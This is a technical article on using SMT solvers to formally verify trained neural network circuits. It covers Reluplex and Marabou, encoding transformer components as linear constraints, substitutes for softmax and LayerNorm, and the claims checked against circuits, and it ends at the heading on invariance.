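# Formal verification of neural network circuits with SMT solvers

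## Circuits, solvers and proof by failed search

Formal verification of neural network circuits uses an automatic solver to prove that a small part of a trained network behaves in a stated way on every input in a declared set. It combines mechanistic interpretability with formal verification. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained network into parts a person can understand. In formal verification, which comes from hardware and software engineering, engineers write a requirement in logic and use a program to prove or refute it. Researchers began applying such solvers to whole neural networks in the 2010s, and most of the work on circuits dates from 2026.

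A proof covers every input in the declared set, even if that set is infinite, whereas running a network on a thousand prompts tests only those prompts. However, the proof applies only to a specific mathematical object, input set and property, and changing any of these requires a new proof.

### The network and its parts

Most of these circuits come from decoder-only transformers, the design behind GPT-2 and most later language models. Such a model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores each possible next token.

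An embedding table turns each token into a vector, which in the smallest GPT-2 is a list of 768 numbers. This vector starts the residual stream at that token's position: a running total that later components read and add to. Attention heads carry information from one position to another. From the residual stream a head computes a query q, a key k and a value v at each position, using trained weights. At position i it then forms the sum

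Σ a(i,j) · v(j), taken over all positions j up to i,

where the attention weights a(i,j) come from the products q(i) · k(j). A function called softmax turns those products into positive weights that add up to one, so the head draws most on positions whose keys match the query. A final linear map writes the result back into the stream.

An MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector at that position by a weight matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The most convenient nonlinear function for a solver is the ReLU, max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Before each head or block, a normalization step rescales the vector to a standard mean and spread. After the last layer, the model normalizes the final residual again and multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits, one score for each token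 in the vocabulary.

A circuit is a subgraph of this computation that is claimed to produce a given behaviour. For example, after an opening double quote, a model should close the quotation with a double quote, not a single one. A circuit for this might consist of an early MLP block that marks quote characters and a later attention head that copies their type to the end of the text.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) represent the network as a graph G and the circuit as a subgraph C, and let the researcher decide whether a node stands for a neuron, an attention head or a convolution filter. The circuit computes a function only once the researcher has chosen what replaces everything outside it, so two people who keep the same subgraph but choose different replacements are making different claims. Researchers use zeros, average values, or values recorded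 on other inputs. Zeros have been criticized as arbitrary because they may never have occurred in training.

Researchers usually support a circuit with examples and ablations. They run the circuit alone on sample prompts and compare its outputs with those of the full model. They also delete a component (zero ablation sets its contribution to zero) and check whether the behaviour fails. Automated searches start from the full graph, try removing each component in turn, and keep the removal if the measured disagreement stays below a threshold. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues object that earlier searches were either inefficient or relied on inaccurate approximations, and they instead use a gradient-based method to choose which connections to keep.

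Even a better search covers only the inputs someone tried. Hadad and colleagues point out that a circuit can match the model on a finite set of points and differ from it after a small change to one of them. It is also difficult to specify what a circuit is supposed to do, and anyone who wants to use a solver must do this first, because a solver accepts only formulas. In *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) call the notion of a mechanistic interpretation often ad hoc and propose axioms for it.

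### Formulas that a solver can settle

The simplest formulas contain variables that are true or false, joined by and, or and not. A formula is satisfiable if some choice of truth values makes it true. For example, "(p or q) and (not-p or q) and not-q" is unsatisfiable because q must be false, and then the first part requires p to be true while the second requires it to be false. With n variables there are 2ⁿ possible choices. A satisfiability (SAT) engine avoids listing them all by guessing a value for a variable, working out the consequences, and going back to change a guess when it reaches a contradiction.

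Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) also allows formulas to contain numbers and other data. The most important theory here is linear real arithmetic. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) defines it as allowing multiplication only when at least one factor is a rational constant. This allows 3x + 2y ≤ 5 but excludes xy ≤ 5. Formulas that contain products of variables belong to nonlinear real arithmetic.

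An SMT solver divides the work between two programs. The SAT engine treats each inequality as a true-or-false variable and proposes which ones hold. A theory solver then checks whether any real numbers fit that proposal. If none do, the SAT engine records the conflict, backs up and tries another.

For linear real arithmetic, the theory solver is usually a version of the simplex method. It keeps a list of linear equations and gives every variable a current value, a lower bound and an upper bound. The equations hold at every step, but some values may lie outside their bounds. The method picks a variable that is out of bounds and brings it back by adjusting another that still has room to move. This may push another variable out of bounds, which the method then repairs. It stops with a solution when every value lies within its bounds, or with a contradiction when a variable is out of bounds and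 no other variable in its equation can move in the direction needed to bring it back. For example, suppose s = x + y, where x and y lie between 0 and 1 and s must be at least 3. Raising x and y to their limits brings s only to 2, so no solution exists.

A ReLU is not linear, but it consists of two linear pieces. The equation y = max(0, x) means the same as

(x ≥ 0 and y = x) or (x ≤ 0 and y = 0).

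The node is active in the first case and inactive in the second. Once the solver has fixed a case for every ReLU, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and the simplex method can check whether they have a solution.

This procedure always terminates, even if there are infinitely many possible inputs, because the solver works through combinations of cases rather than individual inputs. A formula contains finitely many inequalities, so there are finitely many combinations, and the solver never returns to one it has ruled out. Within a combination, known rules for choosing which variable to adjust prevent the simplex method from cycling.

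A solver that is guaranteed to terminate can still take a very long time, because a network with n ReLU nodes can require 2ⁿ cases. A solver therefore has three possible answers: sat, with an assignment that makes the formula true; unsat, if no such assignment exists; and unknown, if it could not decide, for instance because it reached a time limit.

### Proof by refutation

A claim about a circuit has the form "for every input in the domain, the property holds", where the domain is the declared set of inputs. A solver of this kind looks for one assignment at a time, so the researcher turns the claim round and asks for an exception:

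x lies in the domain, and y is the circuit's output on x, and the property fails for x and y.

If the solver returns unsat, no counterexample exists, and the failed search proves the claim. If it returns sat, its assignment contains a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the encoded network on it. If it returns unknown, the claim is neither proved nor disproved.

**Example – one network, two domains**

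Katz and colleagues illustrate their method on a network with one input x, two ReLU nodes and one output y. The network computes y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). To test the claim that the output always equals the input, the solver searches for an x in the domain with y ≠ x. There are four cases to check.

| Node for x | Node for −x | What the equations give | Domain 0 to 1 | Domain −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
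| active | inactive | x ≥ 0, y = x | no exception | no exception |
| active | active | x = 0, y = 0 | no exception | no exception |
| inactive | inactive | x = 0, y = 0 | no exception | no exception |
| inactive | active | x ≤ 0, y = −x | no exception | x = −0.5, y = 0.5 |

For inputs from 0 to 1, the solver returns unsat, which proves the claim for every number in that range. For inputs from −1 to 1, it returns sat, because the network computes the absolute value of x. The paper says the output is always identical to the input, but under the printed equations this is true only for inputs that are not negative. This mistake is easy to make when reading a network by eye, and a query over the wider domain would have revealed it.

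### Reluplex and Marabou

The method became prominent through its use on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's developers had stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. An array of 45 neural networks could replace the table and take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network had 300 ReLU nodes, took five measurements, such as the distance and angle to the other aircraft, and scored five possible advisories. Earlier certification had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which could not rule out a fault between the simulated points.

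Katz and colleagues built a solver for these networks called Reluplex. On eight simple queries with a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved all eight, while the existing SMT solvers Yices and MathSat solved two each and Z3 and CVC4 solved none. Its main idea is to delay splitting into cases. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for the input and one for the output, and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU relation. It repairs these violations as the simplex method repairs a violated bound, and splits a node into its two cases only after five repairs. It also tightens the bounds on variables as it runs. If a node's input can no longer be negative, the node is active in every remaining solution and needs no split. Splitting on about a tenth of the nodes was often enough to settle all the others.

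Reluplex returned all three kinds of answer. One property required the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 of the 45 networks, in about 110 hours of total computing time, and timed out on the other four. Another query produced an input on which a network gave advice inconsistent with the lookup table, a discrepancy that had also appeared in simulations. For a further property, the solver found counterexamples in 35 networks, but the paper reports that this behaviour later turned out to be acceptable, so the property had been too strict. A counterexample refutes the formula as written, and a person still has to decide whether the fault lies in the network or in the formula.

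Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic for speed and checked the accumulated rounding error, but Katz and colleagues state that these checks do not guarantee that its proofs are sound.

The same paper shows that the problem is NP-complete, even for networks with ReLUs and properties made only of linear constraints. Membership in NP is the easy half: given a proposed counterexample, a single run of the network confirms it. For the other half, the authors turn any logical formula of a standard hard type, 3-SAT, into a network. Such a formula is a list of clauses, each offering three alternatives q₁, q₂ and q₃ with value 0 or 1. One ReLU handles each clause:

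y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

This gives 1 if at least one alternative is true and 0 if none is. The clause values add up to the number of clauses exactly when the whole formula is satisfied. Another ReLU construction keeps real-valued inputs close to 0 or 1. A fast method for verifying every ReLU network would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, which nobody knows how to do. This hardness concerns the worst case, so Reluplex could still succeed on networks of a useful size.

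Marabou followed in 2019 from the same line of work. It supports any piecewise-linear activation function, has its own simplex engine, and can split a hard query into queries over smaller input regions. Its developers report that a later version, *Marabou 2.0* (2024), is on a par with the best verification tools. Marabou also entered that year's verification competition, and *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists its support for residual connections and some nonlinear operations.

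### From whole networks to circuits

The aircraft properties relate a whole network's inputs to its outputs and don't cover what happens in between. Interest in networks' internals grew gradually. *Marabou 2.0* describes research that used Marabou to prove that certain patterns of active and inactive hidden neurons guarantee a fixed prediction. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a small transformer trained to pick the largest of several numbers. They used an understanding of its mechanism to shorten formal proofs of lower bounds on its accuracy.

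In 2026 researchers turned to proving that interpretations of circuits are correct. On January 6 Neel Somani announced *Symbolic Circuit Distillation* (2026), a project that tests whether a short Python program computes the same thing as a circuit. The solver compares the program with a surrogate rather than the circuit itself. The surrogate is a small ReLU network trained to reproduce the circuit's behaviour on short sequences over a small set of tokens.

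In February 2026, Hadad and colleagues instead compared the circuit with the full model. They joined the two into one network with a shared input and checked whether the outputs could differ by more than a set tolerance anywhere in a continuous region. Guy Katz co-wrote both this paper and *Reluplex*, which had already used two side-by-side copies of a network to test robustness. Their experiments are on vision models, however, and use α-β-CROWN, a verifier that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs and is not an SMT solver in the sense used here.

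In a preprint posted in May and rewritten in July, Somani gives small transformer circuits directly to an SMT solver. He also analyzes a circuit at the scale of GPT-2, after replacing its attention with a symbolic program. He explains his reasoning in the essay *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability*, where he argues that showing a mechanism can never do something requires formal methods and is possible only over bounded domains. He does not expect a proof that a language model will never produce harmful output.

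These sources differ in standing. *Reluplex* appeared at an established verification conference, and researchers have built on it for years. *Symbolic Circuit Distillation* was announced on the forum Hacker News, where its author asked for feedback. The later preprint is by a single author, Somani, who acknowledges an OpenAI model's help in drafting the text. Hadad and colleagues wrote before it appeared, so they neither test nor criticise it. The preprint's measurements are Somani's own and come without independent replication, but he has released the code and the result for each input so that others can repeat the checks.

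## Writing a circuit as linear constraints

To encode a circuit for a solver, a researcher writes one or a few constraints for each component and joins them all with "and". The trained weights are constants, so the only variables are the input and the quantities the circuit computes from it.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, preprint, July 2026) lists the operations that are easy to express in linear real arithmetic, including affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector), comparisons, maximum and minimum, piecewise-linear activation functions, and finite choices between linear regions. Much of a transformer consists of these operations, but GPT-2's normalization, activation function and softmax do not fit, so the researcher has to replace or remove them before encoding the model exactly.

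### Weights, sums and deleted edges

A saved model stores its weights as floating-point numbers. Each is a whole number multiplied or divided by a power of two, so it can be written exactly as a fraction. For example, the 32-bit number closest to 0.1 is 13421773/134217728. The solver calculates with these fractions and never rounds, unlike the running network.

An affine map with weight matrix W and constant vector b becomes one equation for each output:

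z(i) = Σ W(i,j) · x(j) + b(i), taken over all inputs j.

The equation is linear because every product in it has a known weight as one factor. The same form covers both matrices of an MLP block, the maps that produce a head's queries, keys and values, and the final matrix that produces the logits. Attention is linear until it multiplies the outputs of the query, key and value maps by each other.

The choice of circuit affects the constraints through the residual stream, because each component's input is a sum of earlier outputs. For a model with one MLP block followed by one attention head, let e be the embedding, m the block's output and h the head's output. Suppose the circuit keeps three edges: embedding to MLP block, MLP block to head, and head to logits.

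| Quantity | Full model | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the MLP block | e | e |
| Input to the head | e + m | m |
| Final residual | e + m + h | h |

To delete the edge from the embedding to the head, the researcher replaces e with zero in the head's input. The MLP block still receives e, so the embedding remains in the circuit. The researcher can instead replace e with an average value, which is a constant vector, and the constraints are just as easy to solve.

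### One unit in solver code

A ReLU becomes the two guarded cases described earlier, one active and one inactive. LeakyReLU differs only in that negative inputs keep a small slope α, for example 0.01:

(x ≥ 0 and y = x) or (x < 0 and y = αx).

Since α is a constant, both cases are linear.

SMT-LIB is the standard text format for solver queries. It puts each operator before its arguments, so (+ a b) means a + b. The operator "ite" means if-then-else, and the slides *Verification of Neural Networks* use it to encode a ReLU in one line. The slides also include a two-input unit that computes z = 2x₁ + 3x₂ − 1. The query below checks whether that unit's output can exceed 22.

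```
(set-logic QF_LRA)
(declare-const x1 Real)
(declare-const x2 Real)
(declare-const z Real)
(declare-const y Real)
(assert (and (>= x1 (- 1)) (<= x1 1)))       ; domain
(assert (and (>= x2 (- 4)) (<= x2 7)))
(assert (= z (+ (* 2 x1) (* 3 x2) (- 1))))   ; weighted sum
(assert (= y (ite (>= z 0) z 0)))            ; ReLU
(assert (> y 22))                            ; claim, negated
(check-sat)
```

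The first line selects linear real arithmetic. The answer is unsat because the largest possible output is 2 + 21 − 1 = 22. If the last assertion used 20 instead of 22, the answer would be sat, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 7 as one counterexample. Replacing the final 0 in the ReLU line with (* (/ 1 100) z) turns the unit into a LeakyReLU with slope 0.01.

For a real network, a script generates these lines. The blog post *Stupid Z3Py Tricks Strikes Back* contains a short Python example for the solver Z3. It takes the weights from a trained network and repeats the network's matrix multiplications on a symbolic variable instead of a number to build the formula. The network has one input and two hidden layers of 20 and 25 ReLU units, and is trained to imitate a fourth-degree polynomial. The script uses Z3 to search for an input between −1 and 1 where the error is at least 0.5. If Z3 finds one, the script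 runs the original network on it to confirm the error.

This query is nonlinear because the polynomial contains x⁴, even though the network is piecewise linear. Z3 can solve it at this size, but the post's author doubts that the approach would scale to realistic networks. To stay within linear arithmetic, a researcher therefore needs linear encodings of both the circuit and the specification.

### Tokens, domains and decisions

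The researcher must also express the choice of each input token in numbers. One way is a one-hot encoding, which gives each position one variable per vocabulary entry and requires these variables to be 0 or 1 and add up to 1. The embedding at that position is then a linear function of the variables. It is the sum of each variable times its token's known vector, plus a constant vector for the position.

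Each variable must be exactly 0 or 1. Suppose token A has the vector (1, 0) and token B has (0, 2). If the solver could set both variables to one half, it would get the vector (0.5, 1), which might belong to no token, making any counterexample built on it useless.

One-hot variables still allow every possible sequence. To restrict the query to a finite domain, the researcher adds a disjunction that lists the permitted prompts:

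(the tokens are those of prompt 1) or (the tokens are those of prompt 2) or …

Somani's small transformer has a vocabulary of 32 tokens, and each of its two tasks has a domain of 128 inputs. A lower and an upper bound on each entry are enough to define a continuous domain, such as all small changes to a vector.

At the output end, the solver has to represent a decision. A language model normally turns its logits into probabilities with another softmax, but this step never changes their order, so the encoding can stop at the logits. "The circuit chooses the double quote over the single quote" then becomes one inequality:

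logit(double) > logit(single).

With more candidates, the chosen token must beat each of the others, which gives several inequalities joined by "and". The negated claim joins their opposites with "or". The researcher must also decide whether a tie counts as a failure, because that determines whether the inequalities are strict.

Where the circuit needs the maximum value itself, and not just its position, *Verification of Neural Networks* gives a direct encoding. For y = max(x₁, x₂), the constraints are

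y ≥ x₁ and y ≥ x₂ and (y ≤ x₁ or y ≤ x₂).

The inequalities outside the brackets stop y from being too small, and the choice inside the brackets forces y to equal one of the two inputs.

### How cases multiply, and how bounds remove them

An activation pattern specifies which of two cases each unit is in, so n ReLU or LeakyReLU units have up to 2ⁿ patterns. Within one pattern, the piecewise-linear part of the circuit is a single affine map.

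The formula stays short, with a number of ReLU disjunctions proportional to n, but the number of combinations of cases grows exponentially. The online guide *SMT and MILP Solvers for Verification* at one point wrongly attributes the difficulty to an exponential number of disjunctions, although its comparison of methods gives the correct number.

Many of these combinations can never occur. The polynomial network above has 45 ReLU units, so it has 2⁴⁵ patterns, about 35 trillion. Because its input is a single number, each of the 20 units in the first layer can switch at most once as the input increases, which divides the input range into at most 21 intervals. Within each interval, each of the 25 units in the second layer can also switch at most once. This gives at most 20 + 21 × 25 = 545 switching points, and so at most 546 intervals with a fixed pattern. Circuits with many inputs have no such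 small limit, and the solver has to determine which patterns are impossible.

Bounding the inputs does this with the least computation. In the code above, z ranges from −15 to 22, so both cases are possible. If we narrow the domain to 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 4 ≤ x₂ ≤ 7, then z is at least 0 + 12 − 1 = 11, so the unit is always active and the solver can replace the two cases with y = z. The solver can then use the bounds on y to bound the next layer. If the prompt is fixed and there are no other unknowns, every weighted sum is a known number and no cases remain.

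Bounds calculated this way can be much too wide, because the calculation treats related quantities as independent. In an example from the documentation of LeanCert, a library for the proof assistant Lean, a value and the mean of its vector both lie between 0.9 and 1.1. Simple interval arithmetic puts their difference between −0.2 and 0.2, even if all the vector's entries are equal and the difference is therefore zero. Wide bounds never rule out a case wrongly, but they fail to rule out some cases that tighter bounds would.

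Bounds are also useful for units that remain undecided. If x lies between a negative lower bound l and a positive upper bound u, every point of the ReLU satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, and y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

Together, these inequalities describe a triangle that contains the ReLU's graph. With l = −15 and u = 22, the last one becomes y ≤ 22(x + 15)/37. A solver can test the triangle before it splits the unit into cases. If the triangle contains no counterexample, the solver doesn't need to split. A counterexample in the triangle may lie off the ReLU's graph, so the solver has to check further.

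Mixed-integer linear programming, another common method for verifying networks, uses the same bounds. It adds a variable δ, which must be 0 or 1, and writes the ReLU as

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ x − l(1 − δ), and y ≤ uδ.

The constraints force y = x when δ = 1 and y = 0 when δ = 0. The solver first lets δ take any value between 0 and 1, which gives exactly the triangle, and then branches on whether δ is 0 or 1. The search still takes exponential time in the worst case.

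### Sparsemax in place of softmax

Softmax takes the exponential of each attention score and divides it by the sum of these exponentials. Linear arithmetic cannot express exponentials, and no finite number of linear pieces reproduces them exactly. Somani therefore replaces softmax with sparsemax, which Martins and Astudillo introduced in *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016) for classification and attention, not for verification. They wanted a function that could give some items a weight of exactly zero, which softmax never does.

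Sparsemax returns the list of weights closest to the scores in ordinary (Euclidean) distance, among all lists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Martins and Astudillo show that this closest list always has the form

p(i) = max(0, z(i) − τ),

where z(i) are the scores and τ is the one threshold that makes the weights add up to 1. The entries with positive weight form the support.

**Example – three attention scores**

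When scores are sorted in descending order, as in 1, 0.6 and −0.5, the k-th score belongs to the support if 1 plus k times that score is greater than the sum of the first k scores.

- For k = 1, the test is 1 + 1 > 1, which is true.
- For k = 2, it is 1 + 1.2 > 1.6, which is true.
- For k = 3, it is 1 − 1.5 > 1.1, which is false.

The support therefore contains the first two scores. The threshold is their sum minus 1, divided by their count: (1.6 − 1)/2 = 0.3. Subtracting it from each of these scores gives weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the third weight is 0. Softmax would give about 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12, so the third position would still contribute.

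While the support consists of the first two entries, the threshold is (z(1) + z(2) − 1)/2, and the weights are

p(1) = (1 + z(1) − z(2))/2, p(2) = (1 − z(1) + z(2))/2, p(3) = 0.

These formulas are linear. If the first score rises by 0.1, the first weight rises by 0.05 and the second falls by 0.05. The formulas hold under two conditions, also linear: the first two scores differ by less than 1, and the third does not exceed the threshold. Each possible support therefore gives one linear case, and three scores have seven possible supports.

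The encoding declares τ as a variable and includes one ReLU-style constraint for each weight, plus the equation p(1) + p(2) + p(3) = 1. Only one value of τ satisfies them all, so any solution the solver finds has the correct threshold, and the encoding does not need to sort the scores.

*Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng et al., 2022) also uses sparsemax-based transformers to work towards exact robustness verification. But sparsemax makes only the step from attention scores to attention weights piecewise linear. The products that compute the scores and the products of the weights and values are still nonlinear.

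### Why LayerNorm and GELU do not fit

GPT-2 normalizes with LayerNorm. For an input vector x with mean μ and standard deviation σ, LayerNorm computes

γ · (x − μ)/σ + β,

where γ and β are trained vectors applied entry by entry. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, with a small constant ε added under the root to avoid division by zero.

Subtracting the mean is linear, and γ and β are constants, but dividing by σ is not linear because σ depends on the input. Ignoring ε, the vectors (1, 0, −1) and (10, 0, −10) both normalize to about (1.22, 0, −1.22), whereas a linear map would make the second output ten times the first. Because σ varies continuously with the input, no finite set of linear cases can represent the division exactly.

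A researcher could declare σ as a variable, define it by an equation for its square, and write y · σ = x − μ for the normalized vector y. But these equations multiply variables by each other and so belong to nonlinear real arithmetic. GPT-2's activation function, GELU, is further out of reach. LeanCert gives the version used in GPT-2 as

0.5 · x · (1 + tanh(√(2/π) · (x + 0.044715 · x³))).

This contains a cube and the hyperbolic tangent, which is built from exponentials. Even nonlinear real arithmetic can't express the hyperbolic tangent exactly. Somani replaces it with LeakyReLU.

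Interpretability researchers often treat σ as a constant when they analyse a model. Measurements by Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) indicate that doing this in a proof would be a serious mistake. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* estimates each attention head's direct effect on the score of the correct next token using a fixed σ, then compares the estimate with the actual effect, measured by subtracting the head's output from the final residual and recalculating σ. On 1,000 text sequences, the average error for the smallest GPT-2 was about 49% of the average size of the effect.

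LayerNorm also links parts of the model that a circuit is supposed to separate. Every component that writes to the residual stream affects σ, and σ rescales everything the next component reads. Deleting one edge therefore rescales the remaining contributions.

### Signed L1 BandNorm

One option is to train a model from the start with a piecewise-linear replacement for LayerNorm. Somani tried several. Simple clamps between affine maps did not center the vector or control its scale. A version based on the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread, made the scaling jump between levels. Leaky clamps without an upper limit let the residual stream grow, and clamps with fixed limits on each entry kept training stable but destroyed the range of values that the network needs. The best performer was Signed L1 BandNorm, which works as follows:

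1. Subtract the mean from every entry.
2. Split the result into two non-negative vectors, one with the sizes of the positive entries and one with the sizes of the negative entries.
3. Adjust each vector's total (its L1 norm) by an L1 projection, which reduces a total that is too large, or by a bounded lift, which raises one.
4. Subtract the second vector from the first and subtract the mean again.
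5. Multiply by a trained vector γ and add a trained vector β.

Like sparsemax, the L1 projection subtracts a common threshold and cuts off at zero, so that the entries add up to a set limit. For example, suppose the input is (5, 3, 1, −1) and the limit is 3 for each side. Centering gives (3, 1, −1, −3). The positive side, (3, 1), adds up to 4, so the projection subtracts 0.5 from each entry to get (2.5, 0.5). The negative side changes in the same way, so the result before the last step is (2.5, 0.5, −0.5, −2.5).

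The whole operation is piecewise linear because no step divides by a quantity that depends on the input. But it is not equivalent to LayerNorm. In the example, the projection raises the ratio of the largest entry to the next from three to five, whereas LayerNorm's division would have kept the ratio at three.

BandNorm also adds cases that the solver must handle. Somani counts about 50 assertions per instance. In some small models, the robustness check returned "unknown" because of the boundaries between cases.

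### Removing normalization after training

The alternative is to train the model with LayerNorm and take the normalization out afterwards. Baroni and colleagues did this for all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced σ with a fixed number: the average standard deviation over all tokens in a training batch, frozen at the moment of replacement. What remains is an affine map, which the next layer can absorb. If that layer has weights W and constants b, it computes

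W(γ · (x − μ)/σ̄ + β) + b,

where σ̄ is the fixed number. Since μ is itself a linear function of x, this simplifies to one new matrix and one new constant vector. Nothing of LayerNorm is left for the solver to encode.

Replacing every instance at once damages the model irreparably. Baroni and colleagues therefore replaced one at a time and fine-tuned the model after each replacement, until it had adapted. They started with the instances before the MLP blocks, layer by layer, went on to those before the attention heads, and finished with the one before the logits. They also added a penalty to the training objective:

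λ · average of (σ − σ̂)²,

where σ is the standard deviation at each token position, σ̂ is a typical value across positions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This teaches the model to keep its standard deviations similar, so that a fixed divisor does less harm. The average for σ̂ leaves out the first token and end-of-text markers, where GPT-2 has unusually large values.

After LayerNorm was removed, the smallest GPT-2 had a loss of 3.0797 on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. The loss measures how little probability a model gives to the correct next token, so lower is better. A control model that kept its LayerNorm and received the same number of fine-tuning steps reached 3.0126, so removal raised the loss by 0.0671. Longer fine-tuning did not close this gap. The original model, without this fine-tuning, had a loss of 3.1006.

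Averages can also hide or exaggerate rare failures. On The Pile, a more varied text collection, the largest GPT-2 without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130.22, against 2.44 for the original. The medians were close, at 1.09 and 1.01. Baroni and colleagues attribute the difference in averages to very few sequences on which the modified model was extremely overconfident.

### What the substitutes cost

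Somani measured how each substitute affects prediction error in models the size of the smallest GPT-2. The baseline is a model he trained himself with softmax, GELU and LayerNorm. The table also gives perplexity on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity also measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Model | OpenWebText loss | Change from baseline | WikiText-103 perplexity |
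|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.1340 | – | 52.98 |
| Sparsemax | 3.1973 | +0.0633 | 55.72 |
| Sparsemax and LeakyReLU | 3.1969 | +0.0629 | 57.19 |
| BandNorm only | 3.3180 | +0.1840 | 61.89 |
| BandNorm, sparsemax and LeakyReLU | 3.3300 | +0.1960 | 62.11 |
| Sparsemax and LeakyReLU, normalization removed | 3.2056 | +0.0716 | 52.51 |

These figures were measured in single training runs, not proved. For instance, the difference of 0.0004 between the two sparsemax models is too small to show that LeakyReLU helps. Adding LeakyReLU does not seem to worsen results on OpenWebText, but it did raise perplexity on WikiText-103.

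An increase of 0.0633 in loss means the model gives the correct token about 6% less probability on average (geometric mean). With all three piecewise-linear replacements, the probability is about 18% lower, mostly because of BandNorm.

Removing normalization increased the loss much less. Somani started from the model with sparsemax and LeakyReLU and fine-tuned it for 5,000 steps, on about 1.3 billion tokens, replacing all 25 LayerNorm instances in sequence by step 3,400. The fixed standard deviations ranged from about 0.031 in early layers to 0.303 near the output, so one shared value would not have suited every layer. The final loss was 0.0087 above that of the starting model and 0.1124 below that of the BandNorm-only model, so Somani used the model without normalization for his later GPT-2-scale work.

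The figure of 0.0087 probably understates the harm from removal because it compares the final model with its starting point, which had not received the extra 5,000 steps. In Baroni and colleagues' experiments, the same kind of comparison made removal look beneficial, and the harm appeared only in comparison with the control model. Somani similarly warns that the improvement on WikiText-103 may partly reflect the additional training.

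## The claims that are checked and what each answer means

Once the constraints describe a circuit, Somani tests four claims about it: that it makes the same decision as a short program, that irrelevant changes to the input do not alter its decision, that every connection in it affects at least one decision, and that small disturbances to the final residual, the circuit's last internal vector, leave the decision unchanged.

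### Domain, candidates, decision and program

All four claims use the same few definitions:

- the domain D, a finite set of inputs, such as all token sequences that fit a template and stay within a fixed length
- the candidate tokens T, the few tokens that the researcher compares
- the projected decision d(C, x), the token in T with the highest logit when circuit C runs on input x
- the reference program P, which gives the correct token in T for each input in D.

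For quote closing, T contains the single and the double quote, and P returns the one that matches the unmatched opening quote.

The projection leaves out most of the vocabulary. In the middle of a quotation, a model may score a comma or an ordinary word above both quotes. This does not affect the claim, which is only about which of the two quotes scores higher.

If the constraints that define the input domain contradict each other, no input satisfies them, so the solver returns unsat for every query and appears to prove that the circuit matches any program. The researcher can catch this mistake by first running the solver on the domain constraints alone to check that at least one input satisfies them.

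**Example – a circuit with one hidden unit**

The input is an opener followed by a filler. The opener is s (a single quote) or d (a double quote), and the filler is a or b. Each token's embedding is one number: 1 for s, −1 for d, 0.2 for a and −0.3 for b. The circuit computes

h = opener + 0.5 · filler, z = LeakyReLU(h) with slope 0.1, logit(s) = z, logit(d) = 0.02.

The candidate tokens are s and d, and P returns the opener. The circuit chooses s when z is above 0.02 and d when z is below 0.02. The margin is the logit of the chosen token minus the logit of the other.

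| Input | h | z | Decision | P | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s, a | 1.1 | 1.1 | s | s | 1.08 |
| s, b | 0.85 | 0.85 | s | s | 0.83 |
| d, a | −0.9 | −0.09 | d | d | 0.11 |
| d, b | −1.15 | −0.115 | d | d | 0.135 |

The next table lists what the researcher asks the solver to find for each claim. For edge necessity, the favourable answer is sat, not unsat.

| Claim | The solver looks for | If unsat | If sat |
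|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence to the program | an input where the decision differs from P | the claim holds on D | the input is a counterexample |
| Invariance | two inputs that differ only in irrelevant ways but lead to different decisions | the claim holds on D | the pair is a counterexample |
| Necessity of one edge | an input whose decision changes when the edge is deleted | the edge is unnecessary on D | the input is a witness that the edge is necessary |
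| Robustness | an input and a small disturbance that together change the decision | the claim holds on D for disturbances of that size | the input and the disturbance are a counterexample |

The answer "unknown" leaves the claim open in every row. It is not weak evidence for either side.

### Equivalence to the program

The claim is that for every x in D, d(C, x) = P(x). Its negation is that some x in D has d(C, x) ≠ P(x), and this is what the solver receives. For the example, the whole query fits in a few lines:

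```
(set-logic QF_LRA)
(declare-const o Real)                        ; opener
(declare-const f Real)                        ; filler
(declare-const h Real)
(declare-const z Real)
(assert (or (= o 1) (= o (- 1))))             ; s or d
(assert (or (= f (/ 1 5)) (= f (- (/ 3 10))))) ; a or b
(assert (= h (+ o (* (/ 1 2) f))))
(assert (= z (ite (>= h 0) h (* (/ 1 10) h))))
(assert (or (and (= o 1) (<= z (/ 1 50)))     ; s, but not chosen
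            (and (= o (- 1)) (>= z (/ 1 50))))) ; d, but not chosen
(check-sat)
```

The last assertion counts a tie as a failure. The solver returns unsat, which matches the table: all four decisions are correct.

If the domain also includes a filler c with embedding 2.4, the researcher adds (= f (/ 12 5)) to the list of fillers and changes nothing else. The solver then returns sat, with o = −1 and f = 12/5, which is the input (d, c). For this input, h = −1 + 1.2 = 0.2, so z = 0.2, which exceeds 0.02, and the circuit decides for s after a double quote. The earlier proof is still correct, but it covers only the four inputs without c.

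Equivalence means only that the circuit and the program make the same decision on every input. The circuit can still compute that decision differently. The example circuit adds part of the filler to the opener, while the program doesn't use the filler at all. Equivalence also ignores the size of the margin, so a narrow margin of 0.11 counts the same as a comfortable one of 1.08. Whether the circuit matches the full model is a separate question, called faithfulness.

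### Invariance to irrelevant changes

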